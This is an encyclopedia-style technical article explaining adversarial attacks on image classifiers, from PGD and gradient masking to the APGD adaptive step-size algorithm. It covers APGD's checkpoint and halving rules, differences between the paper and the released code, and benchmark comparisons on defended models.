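# APGD and masked APGD (MAPGD): adaptive step-size attacks for testing defended image models

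## Background to 2019: testing image models with PGD, and how the test misled

APGD, short for Auto-PGD, searches for small changes to an image that make an image-recognition model give a wrong answer. Researchers use it mainly to test other people's published models that are meant to withstand such changes, by counting the images that the model still gets right. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced APGD to replace an older attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), which had to be tuned by hand and had several times made a weak defence look strong. Masked APGD (MAPGD) is the same algorithm restricted to using only chosen outputs of the model or, in some versions, to changing only chosen pixels.

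### Adversarial examples and the attacker's budget

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has deliberately made a small change so that a model gets it wrong. In the standard illustration, reprinted in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), adding a faint pattern of noise to a photograph of a panda makes a network label it "gibbon", although a person still sees a panda. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They also found that an image that fools one network often fools another with different layers or different training data.

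Researchers make "slightly" testable by measuring the distance between the original image x and the changed image x̃. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) writes this distance as ‖x − x̃‖, and adversarial examples exist for which it is very small. The largest distance the tester allows is the perturbation budget, ε. Under the l-infinity norm, no single colour value may change by more than ε. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and a common budget is 8/255, so each value may go up or down by at most 8. Under the l2 norm, the limit applies to the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the attacker chooses how to distribute the changes across the image. A photo from CIFAR-10, a data set of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values. Changing every value by 8/255 produces an l2 distance of about 1.74. An attacker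 with that l2 budget could instead change three colour values from 0 to 255 and leave the rest unchanged.

The budget is one part of the threat model, the statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask that every defence paper state its threat model, because nobody can falsify the paper's claim without one. The attacker's goal may be untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as success, or targeted, meaning that the model must output one particular wrong label. Most tests are white-box, meaning that the attacker can read the model's weights, compute its gradients and see how the defence works. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should not depend on keeping its design secret. If a defence draws fresh random numbers for each image, the attacker knows how it draws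 them but not which ones will come up.

Real attackers do not restrict themselves to tiny changes in pixel values, and Carlini and colleagues call this kind of threat model highly limited. They argue for keeping it because a model that fails under such a small, well-defined budget will almost certainly fail under a more realistic one.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Its true value is the share for which no allowed change causes an error, but there are too many possible changes to try them all. With whole-number colour values and a budget of 8/255, each value has 17 possible settings, which makes about 10^3780 versions of one CIFAR-10 image. The tester therefore runs an attack, which searches a tiny part of that space.

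If the search finds an adversarial example, the model is not robust on that image. If it finds none, there may be none, or the search may have missed it. The measured robust accuracy can therefore be higher than the true value but never lower. Some methods prove a lower bound on robust accuracy. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) explain in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* that these bounds were usually too small to be useful unless the model had special training, and that the methods did not scale to large data sets such as ImageNet.

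It follows that a weak attack makes a defence look better than it is. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave the gap a name. Let L(θ) be the loss of a model with weights θ on the worst allowed inputs, and L̂(θ, f) its loss on the inputs that a particular attack f finds. The model's obscurity to that attack is

$$\mathrm{Obscurity}(\theta, f) = L(\theta) - \hat{L}(\theta, f).$$

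A model can score well on the test because it has few adversarial examples or because it has many that are hard to find, and the score alone is not enough to determine which.

### PGD, one step at a time

Most white-box attacks on images follow the gradient of a loss, usually the cross-entropy loss. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class, so it rises as that probability falls. The gradient shows whether a small increase or a small decrease in each colour value of the image would raise the loss.

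Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It takes a single step, moving every colour value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Carlini and Wagner point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that its designers wanted speed and never meant it to find the best adversarial example. They credit Kurakin and colleagues with the obvious refinement of taking several smaller steps, which worked better. PGD is this refinement, usually with a random starting point inside the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

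$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

Here x^t is the image after t steps, y is the true label, and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only whether the gradient is positive or negative, so every colour value with a nonzero gradient moves by α. Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the allowed set S around the original image back to the nearest limit. For an l2 budget, the attacker divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, and the projection shrinks the whole change if it exceeds the budget.

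Take one colour value that is 100 in the original image, with ε = 8/255. It may lie anywhere from 92 to 108. Suppose that the attack has already moved it to 107 and that α is 2/255. The gradient at this value comes out as +0.0004, so its sign is +1 and the step leads to 109. That is outside the budget, and the projection puts the value back at 108. Had the gradient been −0.0004 the value would have gone to 105, with no projection needed. (An original value of 3 would have a range from 0 to 11, since nothing can be darker than 0.)

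PGD can fail because its step size is too large or too small. Suppose the loss for the same colour value is highest at 103. With a step of 16, an attack at 108 finds a negative gradient and jumps to 92, where the gradient is positive, so it jumps back to 108. It keeps alternating between these two limits until the run ends. With a step of 2 from a start at 100, the value goes to 102, then 104, then back to 102. It never settles, but it stays within 1 of the best point. With a step of 0.05 and 40 iterations from the same start, the value can move only 2 units, so it stops at 102, before reaching the best point. Crossing the whole range from 92 to 108 at that step would take 320 iterations.

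A real attack changes thousands of values at once, and the best setting for each depends on the others, so nobody can work out the right step size in advance. Carlini and colleagues' rule of thumb is that the number of iterations needed is proportional to the budget and inversely proportional to the step size. They also recommend doubling the iterations to see whether the attack gets stronger. This check catches a step size that is too small, but an attack that bounces between the limits can pass it because more iterations will not help. In Croce and Hein's experiments, the loss under fixed-step PGD levelled off after a few iterations, except with extremely small steps, which did not give better results. Running PGD for 1,000 steps is therefore weaker evidence that a defence works than the number of steps suggests.

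### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues used PGD for defence as well as for attack. Ordinary training picks weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training picks weights that make it small on the *worst allowed version* of each image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

PGD approximately solves the inner maximization, which is the attacker's problem. At every training step, the trainer attacks the current batch of images with the current model, then updates the weights on the attacked images under their correct labels. With k steps of PGD, this takes about k + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. For MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, the team used 40 steps of size 0.01 and a budget of 0.3, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. For CIFAR-10, they used 7 steps of size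 2 and a budget of 8, on the 0–255 scale.

Most of the defended models that researchers later tested with APGD descend from this recipe, because it held up when other defences did not, though it did not make the models immune. The results in the 2018 conference version by Mądry and colleagues illustrate why accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robustness. Their MNIST model classified 98.8% of clean images correctly, 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD and 91.8% under 100 steps. With 100 steps and 20 random restarts, where an image counts as robust only if every run fails, the figure was 89.3%. Better searching alone had lowered the same model's measured robustness by about six points. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 87.3% on clean images to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20.

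To judge how much further the numbers could fall, the team started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images per data set. The runs ended in many different places, but their final losses were close together, with no outliers. The team therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, and called PGD a universal "first-order adversary". The evidence came from their own models, both normally and adversarially trained, but some other people's defences had quite different loss surfaces.

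### Gradient masking

PGD relies on the gradient to lead it to adversarial examples. Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist but the gradient doesn't lead to them. The simplest case is a defence that rounds every colour value to one of a few levels before the network receives the image. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero. PGD steps by the sign of the gradient, which is also zero, so it stays where it started and the tester wrongly records the defence as perfect.

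In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) described three ways a defence's design can mask gradients. Some defences contain a non-differentiable or numerically unstable part, which makes gradients missing or wrong ("shattered"). Others use randomness, so the gradient differs on every run and any single one is a poor guide to the average. Others feed an image through a network repeatedly before classifying it, which makes the defence behave like an extremely deep network, where gradients vanish or explode.

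The same paper lists symptoms that should make a tester suspicious:

- a one-step attack does better than a many-step attack;
- a black-box attack, which uses no gradients, does better than a white-box one;
- random sampling turns up adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed;
- a larger budget does not increase the attack's success, or an unlimited one does not bring it to 100%.

Each of these is impossible or nearly impossible for a properly working white-box attack. For instance, an attacker with no limit on the change can replace the panda with a picture of a gibbon.

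Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with parts of a defence that block the gradient. Suppose that a defence cleans the image with some function g and then classifies it with a network f. The attacker runs the real g in the forward pass, so the network receives the same input as it would in use. In the backward pass, which computes the gradient, the attacker replaces g with a smooth stand-in. Cleaning is supposed to leave the image nearly unchanged, g(x) ≈ x, so the simplest stand-in is the identity function, and the gradient of f(g(x)) becomes the ordinary gradient of f at the cleaned image. This gradient is slightly wrong at every step, so the attack often needs more iterations. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in in the forward pass as well made the attack many times weaker or made it fail completely.

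Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with randomness. If the defence applies a random transformation t to the image, the attacker maximises the *average* loss over many draws of t instead of the loss for one draw. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so in practice the attacker runs the model several times at each step and averages what comes back. Against one randomised defence, ten runs per step were enough. A defence that is both random and non-differentiable calls for the two techniques together. *Stochastic Security* (2020), a paper on a defence of this kind, gives the combined gradient as

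$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \nabla_{\hat{x}_h} L\Big(\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} f(\hat{x}_h),\, y\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_h \sim T(x).$$

The attacker cleans the image H times with the random procedure T and averages the model's logits (raw class scores) over the H cleaned copies. The attacker then computes the loss from that average, takes its gradient at each copy, and uses the mean of those gradients as the gradient at the original image, as if T left the image unchanged.

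### What the 2018 re-tests found

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from ICLR 2018 that had been claimed, but not proven, to withstand white-box attacks. They kept each paper's own threat model. They found that seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, and their new attacks broke six of those completely and one in part. The table lists the cases that have figures to compare.

| Defence | What obstructs the gradient | Accuracy in the original evaluation | Accuracy after the re-test |
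|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10 | Colour values become strings of 0s and 1s | 50% | 0% |
| The same with adversarial training | As above | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations, ImageNet | Non-differentiable and random image repair | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | A long chain of computation that "purifies" the image | 46% | 9% |

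In the second row, adding thermometer encoding to Mądry's adversarial training had made the model *worse*, since plain adversarial training keeps 47% at the same budget. The published figure had made it look like a great advance because the model had trained against an attack too weak to find its real weaknesses. The original paper did contain a warning sign, as adversarial examples copied from a different model cut accuracy to 67%, well below the 80% that survived the white-box attack. The random resizing paper had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible", but EOT carried out such an attack.

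The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the nearest one that a generative network can produce. The defended model still classified 55% of the attacked MNIST images correctly. The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, and the re-test could not reduce the accuracy of either below the level originally claimed.

The re-test covered defenses from only one conference, which is a narrow sample. Its results don't depend much on sampling, though, because each adversarial example itself demonstrates a failure of the defense. Anyone can check this by feeding the example to the defended model and looking at the label. For PixelDefend, the team had to use a related generative model in place of the original.

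Uesato and colleagues reached much the same conclusion using SPSA, an attack that does not use the model's gradients. SPSA picks a random pattern of +1s and −1s, measures the loss after a small move along the pattern and after the opposite move, and estimates a slope from the difference. Averaging over many patterns gives a usable direction. The attack reduced PixelDefend's accuracy from 75% to under 10% (the 75% comes from their own standardised conditions, while the 46% in the table comes from a plain classifier). It reduced the accuracy of a denoising defence on ImageNet from 75% to 0%, but adversarial training stayed near its published 47%.

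None of this required a strange component in the model. Plain PGD with unlucky settings could mislead on its own, as a method called logit pairing soon made clear. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained networks to give similar logits to pairs of images, such as a clean picture and its attacked version, and reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under white-box PGD, up from 1.5%. According to Mosbach and colleagues, Engstrom and others then brought one such ImageNet model down to 0.6%. Mosbach's team examined the cheaper relatives of the method, among them logit squeezing, which penalises large logits. These are their figures for MNIST, with a budget of 0.3:

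| Model | PGD: step 0.01, 40 iterations, 1 run | PGD: step about 0.2, 200 iterations, 1 run | The same with 10,000 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The left-hand column uses the default settings of the time, which came from Mądry's training recipe. They overestimate the adversarially trained model's accuracy by about seven points and the logit-squeezing model's by 65. Plots of the loss around the test images show why. The regularised models have a crumpled loss surface with many local maxima, where small steps get stuck at once, and for some images only a few starting points in 10,000 lead to a successful attack. The idea of a "first-order adversary" assumed the opposite kind of surface. How far one can trust a given PGD setting therefore depends on the model,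 and nobody yet knows the right setting for a new defence. SPSA did hint at the problem, because it reduced the logit-squeezing model's accuracy to 54.1%, lower than default PGD did, which is one of the symptoms listed above. But 54.1% was still a large overestimate.

### Practice in 2019

By 2019 a careful evaluation took a lot of manual work. Carlini and colleagues advised testers to plot attack success against the number of iterations, try different step sizes, start from random offsets (at least ten had worked well in earlier studies), and shrink the step if the loss did not improve steadily. They also warned that running even a strong existing attack with its default settings was not enough, and asked for an adaptive attack, designed for the particular defence.

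*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) explains how to tune PGD. It reports that, over a year of testing on four data sets, the popular combination of the sign of the gradient, the cross-entropy loss and a fixed step of around ε/10 was *always* suboptimal. An attacker could replace the sign step with momentum, which carries part of the previous move into the next, as Dong and colleagues had proposed in 2018, or with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the size of each coordinate's update. Adam gave Gowal's team their most consistent results. They usually started with a step of 0.1, cut it tenfold halfway through the run and again at the three-quarter mark, and then adjusted from there for each model.

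Their own contribution was the MultiTargeted attack. An untargeted attack often maximises the margin loss, which is the highest wrong logit minus the true one. The trouble is that the wrong class that happens to be closest at the start may be one that the attacker can never reach within the budget. Imagine an image that can move only left or right. To the right, class 1 gains on the true class but runs out of budget just before overtaking it; to the left, class 2 does overtake. A run that starts on the right half climbs towards class 1 and fails. With two random starts the attack succeeds 75% of the time. MultiTargeted instead spends one run on each wrong class t, using the loss

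$$\hat{L}(z, y) = -z_y + z_t,$$

where z are the logits, and so it always finds class 2. For a model that behaves linearly within the budget, the paper proves that this finds an optimal attack after C − 1 runs, where C is the number of classes. Real networks are only roughly linear, some much less than others, and so the proof does not carry over to them directly.

Results on public leaderboards support this. The table gives robust accuracy, so the strongest attack has the lowest number in each column. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training with a different loss.

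| Attack | Mądry's MNIST model, ε = 0.3 | Mądry's CIFAR-10 model, ε = 8/255 | TRADES CIFAR-10 model, ε = 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack quoted on the leaderboard | 89.62% | 45.21% | 56.53% |
| PGD, tuned by Gowal and colleagues | 88.21% | 44.51% | 53.70% |
| MultiTargeted | 88.43% | 44.05% | 53.07% |
| Both combined | 88.36% | 44.03% | 53.07% |

On the MNIST model, MultiTargeted did not beat well-tuned PGD. The 88.36% accuracy in the paper's abstract comes from the combined attack, which was also slightly weaker than PGD alone (88.21%). Gowal and colleagues attribute this to the model being far from linear around its test images, which makes many restarts matter more than the choice of loss. They used 1,800 runs of 1,000 steps each, or up to 1.8 million gradient computations per image, compared with 5,000 for the leaderboard entry. MultiTargeted did beat PGD on both CIFAR-10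 models, which are closer to linear.

The differences are small compared with the collapses in accuracy in 2018, as one would expect of models that are robust to some degree, but they can still change a ranking. When tested with regular PGD on ImageNet, a network with special denoising layers did better than the same network without them, but the two did equally well when tested with MultiTargeted.

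The people running the test had to do all of this tuning, and they had often built the defence themselves. Croce and Hein later observed that researchers could evaluate a defence poorly even when they tried to follow the 2019 guidelines. They blamed the lack of a procedure that worked reliably without retuning for each new defence, and singled out PGD's fixed step size and cross-entropy loss as likely causes.

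## March 2020: how APGD sets its own step size

Croce and Hein blamed three features of PGD for its unreliable results. Its step size is fixed, which does not guarantee convergence even on a convex problem, and the outcome depends heavily on the value the tester picked. Its updates also don't depend on the total number of iterations, so a run of 1,000 steps starts out exactly like a run of ten. Finally, PGD doesn't adjust to its progress, and the step size stays the same whether the loss has been climbing steadily or jumping up and down.

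APGD keeps PGD's gradient step and projection, and adds momentum, a record of the best point so far and a rule for halving the step size. A run starts with large steps that explore the allowed set and usually ends with small ones around the best point found. How quickly the steps shrink depends on how the loss changes during the run.

### The first step and the best point so far

The attacker supplies a loss f to maximise, the allowed set S around the original image, a starting image x^(0) and a number of iterations N_iter. The model and the true label stay fixed, so f depends only on the image. The first iteration is an ordinary PGD step:

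$$x^{(1)} = P_S\big(x^{(0)} + \eta\,\nabla f(x^{(0)})\big).$$

P_S is the projection back into the budget and η is the step size. The PGD formula in the previous section used α for the step size, but Croce and Hein use α for the weight in the momentum formula below. The gradient term has the same form as in PGD, and that form depends on the norm.

The first step size is always 2ε, the full width of the range in which a colour value may move (16/255 when ε = 8/255). Wherever a value starts in that range, a step this large takes it to or past one of its limits, and the projection then sets it to that limit.

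APGD starts with a large step. On MNIST, where the budget is 0.3, the first step is 0.6. Croce and Hein point to the success of random restarts in ordinary PGD, which suggests that an attacker gains by using the whole allowed set. Mosbach and colleagues' tests of logit pairing had also shown that attacks with small steps easily get stuck.

After the first step, APGD compares f(x^(0)) with f(x^(1)) and stores the higher value as f_max and the image that produced it as x_max. After each later step, it updates both if the new image has a higher loss. APGD can therefore return the highest-loss image it found, whereas a PGD run that returns its last image can end with a lower loss than it reached earlier. Storing these values adds almost no computation, because the attack already runs the model on each new image to get the next gradient.

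### Momentum

From the second step on, each iteration has two parts:

$$z^{(k+1)} = P_S\big(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\nabla f(x^{(k)})\big),$$

$$x^{(k+1)} = P_S\big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,(z^{(k+1)} - x^{(k)}) + (1-\alpha)\,(x^{(k)} - x^{(k-1)})\big).$$

The image z^(k+1) is where plain PGD would go next. APGD sets α to 0.75, so it moves three quarters of the way there and adds a quarter of its previous move. With α = 1, the update would be plain PGD. The second projection is necessary because the added quarter can push a value out of its range. For example, suppose a value with an upper limit of 108 has just gone from 100 to 107 and the gradient is still positive. The formula gives 107 + 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 7 = 109.5, and the projection reduces this to 108.

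Croce and Hein added a momentum term because the early steps are very large and they wanted each one to keep some bias from the steps before it.

To see the effect on a single colour value, suppose the attack starts at the original image's value of 100 and can move it anywhere from 92 to 108. The loss is highest at 105 and falls off evenly on both sides. As in the earlier example, plain PGD with a step of 16 jumps between 108 and 92 for the whole run, and it never gets closer than 3 to the best value.

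APGD also goes to 108 first. Its second step gives 108 + 0.75 × (92 − 108) + 0.25 × (108 − 100) = 98, and its third gives 103, which is 2 away from the best value, 105. The next steps give 108, 97.25, about 102.6 and 108 again. Momentum stops the value from jumping between the two limits, but the value now cycles through three points. APGD needs a smaller step to settle near 105.

### When to consider a smaller step

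APGD considers halving the step size only at certain iterations, called checkpoints. Croce and Hein fix them as fractions of the whole run:

$$w_j = \lceil p_j\,N_{\mathrm{iter}} \rceil, \qquad p_0 = 0,\quad p_1 = 0.22,\quad p_{j+1} = p_j + \max\{p_j - p_{j-1} - 0.03,\; 0.06\}.$$

The first period takes up 22% of the run. Each later period is shorter than the one before it by 3% of the run, with a minimum length of 6%. For 100 iterations, the periods are 22, 19, 16, 13, 10, 7, 6 and 6 steps long, which puts the checkpoints at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

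APGD sets its checkpoints according to the length of the run. A 1,000-iteration run reaches its first checkpoint at iteration 220, so it is still taking full-size steps at iteration 100, when a 100-iteration run has finished. Stopping a 1,000-iteration attack at iteration 100 therefore doesn't show how a 100-iteration attack would have done.

### The two conditions for halving

At each checkpoint, APGD halves the step size if at least one of two conditions holds. Condition 1 concerns how often the loss has gone up since the last checkpoint:

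$$r_j < \rho\,(w_j - w_{j-1}), \qquad \rho = 0.75.$$

Here r_j is the number of steps that have raised the loss since the last checkpoint. If these steps make up less than three quarters of the period, the step size is probably too large and APGD halves it. The first period of a 100-iteration run has 22 steps, so the threshold is 0.75 × 22 = 16.5, and at least 17 steps must raise the loss for the step size to stay at 16/255 under this condition.

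A run can pass this test without getting anywhere. Imagine that the loss climbs for four steps, drops back on the fifth, and then does the same again. It rises 80% of the time but never gets above its old maximum. Condition 2 catches such cycles:

$$\eta^{(w_{j-1})} = \eta^{(w_j)} \quad\text{and}\quad f_{\max}^{(w_{j-1})} = f_{\max}^{(w_j)}.$$

Condition 2 holds if APGD did not halve the step size at the previous checkpoint and has found no better point since. The first requirement gives a newly halved step size one full period to produce an improvement, because only Condition 1 can trigger another halving at the next checkpoint.

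Whenever APGD halves the step size, it also resets the image to x_max, the best point found so far. A smaller step searches a smaller area, so it makes sense to search around the best candidate rather than wherever the last large step landed. A random restart, by contrast, begins a new run from a new random point.

In the example with one colour value, the loss rises on only 8 of the first 22 steps, so APGD halves the step from 16 to 8 and returns to 103, the best value so far. With the released code's order of operations, the next three steps lead to about 106.8, 101.8 and 105.2. After 25 steps, the value is within 0.2 of the best possible one. A real image won't behave this neatly because its thousands of colour values share one step size, but the mechanism is the same.

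### A run of 100 iterations

The table shows how the step size changes during a run with ε = 8/255. The middle columns describe an invented run, and the last column gives the smallest possible step sizes, which occur if APGD halves the step at every checkpoint. Step sizes are in units of 1/255 and start at 16.

| Checkpoint | Steps in period | Rises needed | Rises in the example | New best point? | Step size afterwards | If halved every time |
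|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | 17 | 12 | yes | 8 | 8 |
| 41 | 19 | 15 | 16 | yes | 8 | 4 |
| 57 | 16 | 12 | 13 | no | 4 | 2 |
| 70 | 13 | 10 | 10 | no | 4 | 1 |
| 80 | 10 | 8 | 5 | yes | 2 | 0.5 |
| 87 | 7 | 6 | 6 | yes | 2 | 0.25 |
| 93 | 6 | 5 | 3 | yes | 1 | 0.125 |
| 99 | 6 | 5 | 4 | no | 0.5 | 0.0625 |

At checkpoint 57, the loss has risen often enough, but the attack has found no new best point and the step size did not change at checkpoint 41, so Condition 2 applies and APGD halves the step size to 4. At checkpoint 70, there is still no new best point, but the step size stays at 4 because APGD halved it at the previous checkpoint and the loss has risen ten times, just enough to meet the threshold.

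If the loss keeps reaching new maxima, APGD leaves the step size at 16/255 for the whole run. Gowal and colleagues' hand-tuned schedule cut the step size at fixed times, regardless of the loss.

Halving the step size at checkpoint 99 hardly matters. In the paper's listing, the last step comes before this check, so the new step size is never used. The released code uses it for only one step.

### Differences between the paper and the code

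*apgd eval*, a copy of the released code on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, uses the constants from the paper: 0.75 for both α and ρ, a first step of 2ε, and 0.22, 0.03 and 0.06 for the checkpoints. It differs from the paper in some details:

- It halves the step when the share of rises is *at most* 75%, where the paper requires it to be below 75%. In a 100-iteration run this changes only the 16-step period that ends at 57, which needs 13 rises instead of 12.
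- For the very first step, it compares the new loss with a stored zero instead of the loss at the starting image. Cross-entropy is practically always above zero, so the first step counts as a rise whatever it does, and 16 rises among the other 21 steps are enough.
- Condition 2 cannot apply at the first checkpoint. This matters only if the loss has risen at least 17 times and still never exceeded its starting value.
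- It rounds the lengths of the periods down to whole steps, with a minimum of one, whereas the paper rounds the checkpoints up. At 100 iterations the results are the same. At 25 iterations the paper's formula gives eight checkpoints (6, 11, 15, 18, 20, 22, 24 and 25), while the code checks after steps 5, 9, 12 and 14 and then after every single step.

These details matter little at 100 iterations, but the rounding can matter in short runs. Torchattacks, a PyTorch attack library, includes a version of APGD with the same rounding and a default of only 10 steps. From the second step on, it checks after every step whether to halve the step size, so it can halve it eight times before the last step, leaving a final step size of 0.0625/255. With the default settings, a tester gets very little of the long exploration phase that Croce and Hein designed.

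The code also specifies details that the formulas omit. It keeps a separate step size for every image in a batch, so the attack may still be taking large steps on one image while taking tiny steps on another. It saves any misclassified image it finds, even if another point in the search has a higher loss, so an attack can succeed at a point that never becomes x_max. When it returns to the best point, it reuses the gradient stored for that point, so a run of 100 iterations takes 101 gradient computations.

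Neither the listing nor the code resets the momentum when the attack returns to x_max. In the next update, the "previous move" is therefore the jump from the image before the last step to x_max, and a quarter of that jump carries over into the new step.

### APGD against PGD on four standard models

Croce and Hein compared PGD and APGD on four adversarially trained models, two for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10. For each dataset, one model came from Mądry and colleagues and the other was trained with TRADES. They attacked 1,000 test images per model, using the cross-entropy loss under the l-infinity norm. They ran PGD for 1,000 iterations with each of seven fixed step sizes, 2ε, ε, ε/2, ε/4, ε/10, ε/25 and ε/100. For a budget ε of 8/255, these range from 16/255 down to 0.08/255. They ran APGD separately with 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 iterations. They then repeated the PGD runs with APGD's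 momentum term added, to see whether momentum alone explained the difference between the attacks.

They plotted the highest average loss and the lowest robust accuracy found so far at each iteration. They reported the losses only as curves, not as numbers. Plotting the best value so far avoids penalizing PGD when its final image is a bad one. APGD reached a higher loss and a lower robust accuracy than plain PGD on all four models, often in far fewer iterations. PGD's loss curves flattened out below APGD's whatever the step size.

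Longer APGD runs raised the loss more slowly at first and ended higher, as one would expect from their longer exploration phase.

Compared to PGD with momentum, APGD again reached the highest loss for every number of iterations. The paper's first version says that APGD had the lowest robust accuracy "in most of the cases", while the later version says that it always did. The gap in accuracy was evidently small in some cases.

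Croce and Hein also ran the attacks on the full test sets, with 100 iterations and 5 random restarts each, and printed the robust accuracies. These are the results for the same four models (in %, lower means a stronger attack):

| Model | PGD, step ε/10 | PGD, ε/4 | PGD, 2ε | With momentum, ε/10 | With momentum, ε/4 | With momentum, 2ε | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, MNIST | 90.75 | 90.88 | 91.97 | 90.37 | 90.29 | 91.03 | 89.40 |
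| TRADES, MNIST | 94.07 | 94.10 | 95.27 | 93.97 | 93.80 | 94.32 | 93.14 |
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 44.93 | 44.83 | 46.46 | 44.94 | 44.81 | 44.99 | 44.56 |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 55.28 | 55.24 | 56.24 | 55.25 | 55.21 | 55.30 | 55.08 |

The gain is largest on MNIST. On Mądry's model, APGD beats the best plain PGD by 1.35 points, or 135 of the 10,000 test images. Momentum accounts for about a third of this, lowering the best fixed-step result from 90.75% to 90.29%. The remaining 0.89 points come from the rest of the algorithm, but the table doesn't separate the effect of halving the step size from that of returning to the best point. Gowal and colleagues had found that this model is far from linear around its test images, and a wider search plausibly helps most on such a model.

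On CIFAR-10, APGD beats the best fixed step by only 0.25 points on Mądry's model and 0.13 on the TRADES model, or 25 and 13 images. Someone who already knew to use a step of ε/4 would have learned almost nothing new about these two models from APGD, but using a step of 2ε without momentum would have overestimated their robustness by 1.9 and 1.2 points.

APGD can't make up for a very large difference in computation either. Gowal and colleagues' tuned PGD had lowered the accuracy of Mądry's MNIST model to 88.21%, compared with 89.40% for APGD, but it used up to 1.8 million gradient computations per image. Five APGD runs of 100 iterations need about 500.

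### The wider comparison, and six models where PGD won

Croce and Hein repeated the test on all 43 deterministic l-infinity models in their study. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD alone had the lowest robust accuracy on 30 of them. It tied with at least one version of PGD on two, and a PGD version did better on the other eleven. This is a strict test for APGD because it is compared with whichever of six PGD versions did best on each model. Someone testing a new defence wouldn't know in advance which version that would be.

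The best version of PGD varied from model to model. Momentum with a step of ε/4 was slightly better than the other versions on average, but no fixed step was reliable on every model. On an ensemble defence by Pang and colleagues, tested at ε = 0.02, plain PGD left a robust accuracy of 5.96% with a step of ε/4 and 17.23% with a step of 2ε, while APGD left 3.53%. On a defence by Mustafa and colleagues, the larger step worked better. A step of ε/10 left 17.04% and a step of 2ε left 4.39%, slightly below APGD's 4.48%. Results like these are a stronger argument for an automatic step size than the results on the four standard models.

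APGD lost in eleven cases, five of them by less than 0.1 points. In the other six, plain PGD with a constant step of 2ε beat it by 2.2 to 6.8 points. The largest gap was on a CIFAR-10 model by Zhang and Xu, where that version of PGD reduced accuracy to 62.52% and APGD reduced it to 69.36%. Smaller fixed steps did worse than APGD on this model, leaving accuracy above 71%.

Croce and Hein think that these defences probably change the loss surface so that ordinary gradient methods work poorly on it. PGD with such a huge step then works as an "informed random search" that keeps jumping across the allowed set and sometimes lands on an adversarial example. APGD starts with the same step but reduces it when the loss doesn't rise often enough, which weakens the attack on these models. One of the six, an MNIST model by Taghanaki and colleagues, fits this explanation less well, because all the fixed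 steps did about equally well on it, at 20.2% to 20.6%, against 23.8% for APGD.

These results count against the halving rule, but on Zhang and Xu's model, changing the loss improved the attack much more than any change of step size did. When Croce and Hein replaced cross-entropy with their DLR loss, which depends on ratios between the logits, APGD lowered the model's accuracy to 49.40%.

### What "parameter-free" leaves open

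"Parameter-free" in the paper's title means that the user doesn't have to choose a step size. Croce and Hein say the only free parameter left is the number of iterations. In practice APGD has others, but users can leave them at their defaults.

APGD's results also depend on the number of random restarts. The comparison with PGD used five, while the code's default is a single run. Each extra run attacks only the images that earlier runs failed to break, so restarts can lower the robust accuracy but never raise it. Two papers may therefore both report "APGD with 100 iterations" when one used a much more extensive search than the other.

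The user can also choose the loss, which defaults to cross-entropy in both the released code and Torchattacks. The last example shows how much this choice can matter.

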